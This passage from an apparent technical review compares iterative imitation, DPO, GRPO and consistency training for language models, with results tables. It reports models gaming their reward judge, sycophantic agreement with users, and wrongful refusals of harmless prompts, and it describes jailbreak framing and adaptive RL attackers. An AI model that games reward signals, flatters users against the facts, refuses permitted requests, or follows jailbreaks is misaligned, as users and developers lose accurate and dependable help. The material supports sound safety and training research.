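In theory, repeated imitation improves a model quickly. If the model learns to imitate the best of its eight answers perfectly, the best of eight answers from the new model is equivalent to the best of 64 from the original, and a third round raises this to 512. The last column again assumes that quality and errors are normally distributed and that the judge correctly orders 75% of pairs of answers from the starting model.

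| Rounds | Samples per prompt | Equivalent N | Highest win rate against the starting model | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate with the imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | about 78% |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | about 90% |
| 3 | 24 | 512 | 99.8% | 5.24 | about 96% |

Drawing all 16 answers at once would give a ceiling of only 94.1% with an exact judge and about 83% with the imperfect one. Splitting the 16 samples into two rounds is therefore much better, provided that SFT comes close to its target each time. In real runs SFT falls short of its target, and each round carries over the errors and lost variety of the one before.

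The most controlled test of repeated imitation compares it with GRPO rather than DPO. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to solve counting puzzles with whole-number answers. The three training sets were 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts that the model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. Each arm had three seeds. Chaudhry tuned filtered imitation with a 27-run search but used a published recipe for GRPO without tuning it.

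| Training prompts | Filtered imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Sometimes solved, three rounds of imitation | 70.1% | |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so a single round of imitation barely changed accuracy. Three rounds closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on the same prompts. That gain is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The three-round model also trained on more samples for more steps, so fresher answers may not explain the whole gain.

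GRPO's lead over imitation is much more secure. GRPO still leads on all three prompt sets if every truncated imitation answer is counted as right and every truncated GRPO answer as wrong. But GRPO differed from imitation in several ways at once. It learned from wrong answers, compared answers within each group, used a higher learning rate than imitation did on the 73 prompts, and sampled from an updated model 300 times instead of three.

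The imitation baseline also underrepresented hard prompts, as described earlier. They made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 targets, because the baseline kept every correct sample. Most of GRPO's gain was on hard test problems, where training on the mixed prompts raised accuracy from 29% to 58%. Limiting the number of targets per prompt might have closed part of the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

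Selecting prompts in advance did not substitute for sampling new answers during training. Restricting training to the 73 sometimes-solved prompts lowered imitation's score by 2.7 points and changed GRPO's by only one point. GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, so it effectively filters prompts as it trains.

Chaudhry also discusses earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, in which imitating correct answers was competitive with GRPO. Their method resampled at every iteration and used about 860,000 problems, compared with at most 100 here. Frequent resampling and more problems could both explain the different result. *Beyond Reasoning*, the May 2026 study of factual recall, also repeated filtered imitation in rounds, but its DPO arm did not resample, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison either.

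### When the model's own answers are worse

Fresh samples from a weak model can be less useful than old answers from better models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either the model's own answers or answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

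| Source of answers | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B, after SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset, then own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own answers, then own answers | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 did best with its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr did much better when it trained on the dataset first and its own answers second. The differences for Phi-2 are too small to interpret on 805 prompts.

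Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied answers to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality answers close to its own. A simpler explanation is that the SFT version of Zephyr wrote few answers worth learning from, while the dataset contained answers from many other models. The order matters under either explanation, so a developer with a weak starting model may get more from training it for one round on a stronger model's answers and then one round on its own answers than from two rounds on its own answers.

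### When the model learns to exploit the judge

Each round moves the policy further towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. In practice, true quality can fall, although it would keep rising, more slowly than the judge's scores suggest, if the judge's errors were normally distributed and equally large everywhere. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the win rate according to the larger model first rose and then declined as the KL divergence grew, both online and offline. The smaller preference model that judged the online samples also became less accurate as the policy moved away from that model's training data.

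Zhang and colleagues simulated worse judges by flipping preference labels at random. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still improved in each round and finished with an average win rate of 54.4%, compared with 49.1% for offline DPO and 59.6% for DP3O. With 45% flipped, repeated rounds amplified the judge's errors. Iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% and then 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. The final iterative model won only 17% of comparisons with the model it had started from.

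Models often exploit a reward model by writing longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers to chat prompts grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model favoured length. They chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit the effect. Training only on chat also lowered the online model's MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss the chat reward could not show. Training on chat and mathematics together gave 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from mathematics alone.

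Loss of variety can also limit later rounds. In the mathematics runs that resampled, the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell sharply. Adding a loss term that rewards entropy did not reliably prevent this.

### Whether to run another round

A developer who hasn't started training can split the 10,000 prompts into four rounds of 2,500. Sampling, judging and training take about the same compute as in the offline plan, 144 units for DPO and 114 for imitation, but the developer has to wait for each round to finish. Results from three-round DPO suggest evaluating this schedule only after the last round, because the early rounds use few prompts.

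If the offline run is already complete, a second round on all the prompts takes as many units again, even if the developer doesn't repeat the search for settings. The developer can first use about 36 units on another epoch with the old DPO pairs, or on a new run with soft labels. If either works as well as new samples would, the second round is unnecessary.

A small test can estimate how much the new samples would add. The developer takes 500 prompts outside the training set and draws nine answers to each from the trained model. The training judge picks the best of the first eight, and a second judge compares it with the ninth. This takes about 6 units. Running the same test on the starting model and comparing the result with the first round's actual gain shows how much of the available improvement training tends to capture.

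Suppose that, before training, the best of eight won 78% of these comparisons, and that the trained model then won 65% against the starting model. On the log-odds scale these are 1.27 and 0.62, so training captured about half of the available improvement. If it does so again, the second round would give roughly these results:

| Best of eight against an ordinary answer from the trained model | Predicted win rate of round two over round one |
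|---|---|
| 75% | 63% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 55% | 52% |

The developer had decided that extra cost was worthwhile only for a win rate of at least 55%. Another round is therefore worth running if the best of eight answers wins clearly more than 60% of comparisons. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about four points, so the developer would need more test prompts to interpret a result between 56% and 64%. The 60% threshold rests on the rough assumption that training captures the same share of the gain each time, and later rounds may capture less.

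A low win rate can have two causes. If the training judge gives all eight answers similar scores, the model's answers no longer vary in useful ways, and harder prompts or answers from another model will help more than resampling. If the scores differ widely but the second judge rates the answers as equal in quality, the training judge is no longer reliable on the model's answers. The developer should replace or retrain it before running another round with either DPO or imitation.

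## The same choice in training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

Safety training often aims to remove one unwanted behaviour without making the model worse at anything else. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with the user against the facts, for example by accepting that 2 + 2 = 5 because the user says an expert told them so. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, often by presenting the request as part of a story or role-play. In both cases, the model usually behaves well when asked the same question plainly, so its answer to the plain question can serve as a training target.

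*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation of these plain answers with DPO on five Google models. Both methods used the same chosen answers, so the comparison tests fairly directly whether adding a rejected answer helps.

### Answers from the clean prompt

The imitation method is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The developer gives the model a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and records its answer $y^+$. The developer then adds a misleading cue to the prompt and fine-tunes the model to answer this wrapped prompt with $y^+$. Training uses the ordinary SFT loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$, for one epoch.

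DPO also trains on the wrapped prompt, with $y^+$ as the chosen answer and the model's original response to the wrapped prompt as the rejected answer. A third arm used SFT on "stale" answers from older models, which were GPT-3.5 Turbo for sycophancy and the previous generation of Google models for jailbreaks.

Best-of-N imitation can raise the probability of a rare answer only by a limited amount. Using the clean prompt avoids this limit, because a model that almost never refuses a certain jailbreak may refuse the clean version of the same request almost every time.

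For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. This filter also excludes pairs in which both responses are refusals. Training on such pairs made models refuse less often in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

### Sycophancy

The test added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to MMLU questions. The table shows the share of questions on which the model avoided that answer.

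| Model | Before training | SFT on stale answers | DPO | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% |

BCT beat DPO by 7 to 16 points on four models, and DPO beat BCT by 10 points on the smallest. The 95% intervals are about ±1 point, so those for DPO and BCT don't overlap on any model. But the intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of test questions, and each figure comes from the best run in a search over learning rates. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 7-point gap would be about 2.5 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the same gap would be only about one standard error.

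DPO made Gemini more sycophantic than it was before training. A low enough learning rate would have left the model near its starting score of 86%, so either the search did not include one or validation did not select it. The paper also describes no search over $\beta$. Another possible cause is that Gemini rarely followed the user's suggestion before training. Unless the researchers removed pairs in which the model chose the same option both times, most of its pairs would have differed only in wording.

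*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. They used DPO to train four models to keep a correct answer when the user objects. Three models then gave in less often on all four datasets, but Qwen3-8B, which had given in least often before training, gave in more often on all four. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they are a good reason to count the pairs that contain a real mistake before running DPO on a model that makes few mistakes.

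Neither DPO nor BCT changed accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions by more than two points. SFT on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

### Jailbreaks and wrongful refusals

Irpan and colleagues used ClearHarm and WildguardTest to measure attacks, and XSTest and WildJailbreak, whose prompts look harmful but are not, to measure wrongful refusals. The table gives results for one test of each kind.

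| Model | Attacks that succeed (ClearHarm): before | DPO | BCT | Harmless prompts answered (WildJailbreak): before | DPO | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 20.8% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 76.2% | 89.4% |
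| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 63.8% | 73.1% |

DPO and BCT both stopped most attacks. Across the two attack tests and five models, the intervals separate the two methods in five of ten comparisons. DPO did better in four of those and BCT in one.

On wrongful refusals, the intervals overlap in all ten comparisons. The tests have only 86 and 105 prompts, so if two models differ on 20% of them, a test can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 12 or 13 points. On WildJailbreak, every model answered fewer harmless prompts after DPO than after BCT, by 5.8 points on average. If the methods were equally good, all five differences would be in the same direction about one time in 16. On XSTest, the average gap was only 0.7 points. DPO probably causes somewhat more wrongful refusals in this setup, but the evidence is weak.

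The methods may also have ended up at different points on the same trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts. For each method, the researchers selected the model with the best combined safety and helpfulness score on validation data. On Gemini, SFT on stale answers let through 11.2% of ClearHarm attacks and answered 87.5% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, while BCT let through 2.9% and answered 73.1%. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Plotting every run's attack success rate against its refusal rate would show whether one method is better at the same level of caution. Mixing harmless prompts into the training data, which Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out, would probably reduce wrongful refusals with every method.

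They also tried training on the harmful answers alone, using negative preference optimisation, but could not get it to work well even after much tuning.

### Replacing fixed targets with fresh samples

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, kept the clean and wrapped prompts but dropped the fixed target answers. At each step, the model in training answers the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model, which sees the clean prompt instead, assigns a probability to each token of that answer. Training lowers the KL divergence between the two:

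$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{wrapped}})}\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_{\text{wrapped}},y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{clean}},y_{<t})\Big].$$

Suppose the user suggests option C, and the model picks it with probability 0.6 while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. The term for that token is $\log 6=1.79$, so training makes C less likely. If the model instead samples D, to which it gives 0.3 and the frozen copy gives 0.8, the term is −0.98 and training makes D more likely. The method therefore makes bad answers less likely, as DPO does, but doesn't need pairs. Because it uses fresh samples, it also keeps correcting the mistakes the model still makes.

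On average, the three models picked the user's wrong answer on 15.4% of questions before this training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training. Some of these choices are ordinary errors, because the models pick the same wrong answer about 5.7% of the time when nobody suggests it. Subtracting those errors leaves 9.7, 5.5 and 2.4 percentage points. By this measure, on-policy training removed about three quarters of the suggestion's effect, and SFT removed a little under half.

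The SFT arm was weaker than it could have been. It imitated the model's clean answers without filtering out the wrong ones, although the dataset included the correct answers. For two of the three models, it reused one answer for an average of almost three wrapped versions of each question, while the on-policy arm sampled four new answers per prompt. On-policy training cost roughly eleven times as much per run. The study has no DPO arm, so it can't show whether preference pairs would have closed the gap more cheaply.

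For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests. Both methods lowered the success rate of a fixed set of new jailbreaks from about a third to between 0% and 4%. Most of the difference between the methods appeared only when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model, with up to 40 attempts per request. The attacker succeeded on at least 94% of requests against the untrained models and on 0% or 1% after on-policy training. For SFT, the paper's results table gives 17%, 12% and 0% for the three models, while its main text gives 12% and 4% for the first two.

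### Lost capabilities

The jailbreak training also changed scores on tests that had nothing to do with safety.

| Model | MATH-500: before | SFT | On-policy | IFEval: before | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

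On-policy training prevented gpt-oss-20b from collapsing, but "minimal" understates the degradation in the other results. Qwen3-8B lost 22 points on MATH-500, almost as many as with SFT, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 points on IFEval.

After SFT, gpt-oss-20b also scored 3.5% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model was probably refusing or failing to produce a usable answer rather than lacking the knowledge. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as on-policy training and made five to nine passes over the small training set. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate can substantially reduce this kind of loss. The collapse may therefore be due more to the settings than to imitation.

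### Imitating another model's style

SFT can reduce ability even when the training prompts are harmless and the teacher is stronger than the student. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* (LessWrong, 2026) trained several models on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts. MMLU and IFEval scores mostly held up, but some students did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, which need long reasoning. Qwen models lost ability even when the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

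The researchers tentatively conclude that the student adopts a style of reasoning it has never learned to use well. Their best evidence is that a little SFT on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the lost performance, even though those answers were unrelated to mathematics. A developer training one model to imitate another could mix in some of the student's own answers for the same reason.

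The discussion that followed included a small DPO experiment. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the chosen answers in pirate speech and the rejected ones in normal English. DPO did not reduce the ability of the student, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it did not teach the student to talk like a pirate. Lowering $\beta$ produced some pirate speech, but it also damaged chat and mathematics, and the answers were sometimes just repeated symbols.

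A possible cause is the premature satisfaction described earlier. A long pirate answer may start out hundreds of nats less likely than a normal one, so DPO's weight on the pair can shrink almost to zero while the model is still much more likely to answer in normal English. In a follow-up, every prompt also told the model to play a fictional character, which makes pirate speech less unlikely from the start. A larger Qwen model then answered like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. These tests are informal, but they show why an absence of side effects means little until the developer has checked that the target behaviour changed.

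### What to measure besides the target behaviour

Measuring wrongful refusals takes a much larger test than the ones above. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes about 620 harmless prompts if the models disagree on 20% of them. The developer can't predict from the method whether wrongful refusals will rise or fall. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, SFT on one dataset led the model to refuse 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO lowered this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

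General ability tests should include long answers as well as multiple-choice questions, since MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage described in the LessWrong post. They should also count answers that never finish. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of sycophancy in conversations about autism care, found that DPO made models more prone to repetitive loops than SFT did. The DPO models assigned a much lower probability to stopping where the reference answer ended.

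A sycophancy test should check that the model still changes its answer when given a good reason. On a fact-checking dataset, Ma and colleagues' DPO training made Llama 3.1 8B 33 points less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. SFT on the chosen answers led to a similar trade-off. DPO on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

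Attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that at most 6% of jailbreaks from each of its sources worked on Qwen3-4B before any training. Han and colleagues' fixed jailbreaks worked on the same model 32% of the time, and their trained attacker succeeded on 95% of requests. A safety test should therefore include kinds of attack that were absent from training and, if possible, an attacker that adapts to the trained model. Finding rare failures also takes many prompts, since zero failures in 300 independent attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of 1%.

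Training against one fault can make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods which reliably reduced reward hacking, or gaming the score, consistently increased sycophancy. Developers need to check ordinary preference training for this side effect too. Blank and colleagues found that IPO and several other losses that use rejected answers made *Olmo 3* at least as sycophantic as DPO did. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs written by a large and a small model lowered the sycophancy rate from 35% to 0.6%. The ratio between those two models' own sycophancy rates predicted most of the variation in the trained model's rate, so a developer can measure those rates before training to estimate the risk.

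In the running example, a customer might insist that the shop allows refunds for 90 days when the limit is 30. The developer would test whether the model keeps to the 30-day limit, whether it changes its answer when the customer quotes a real exception from the shop's policy, and whether it still answers ordinary refund questions fully.
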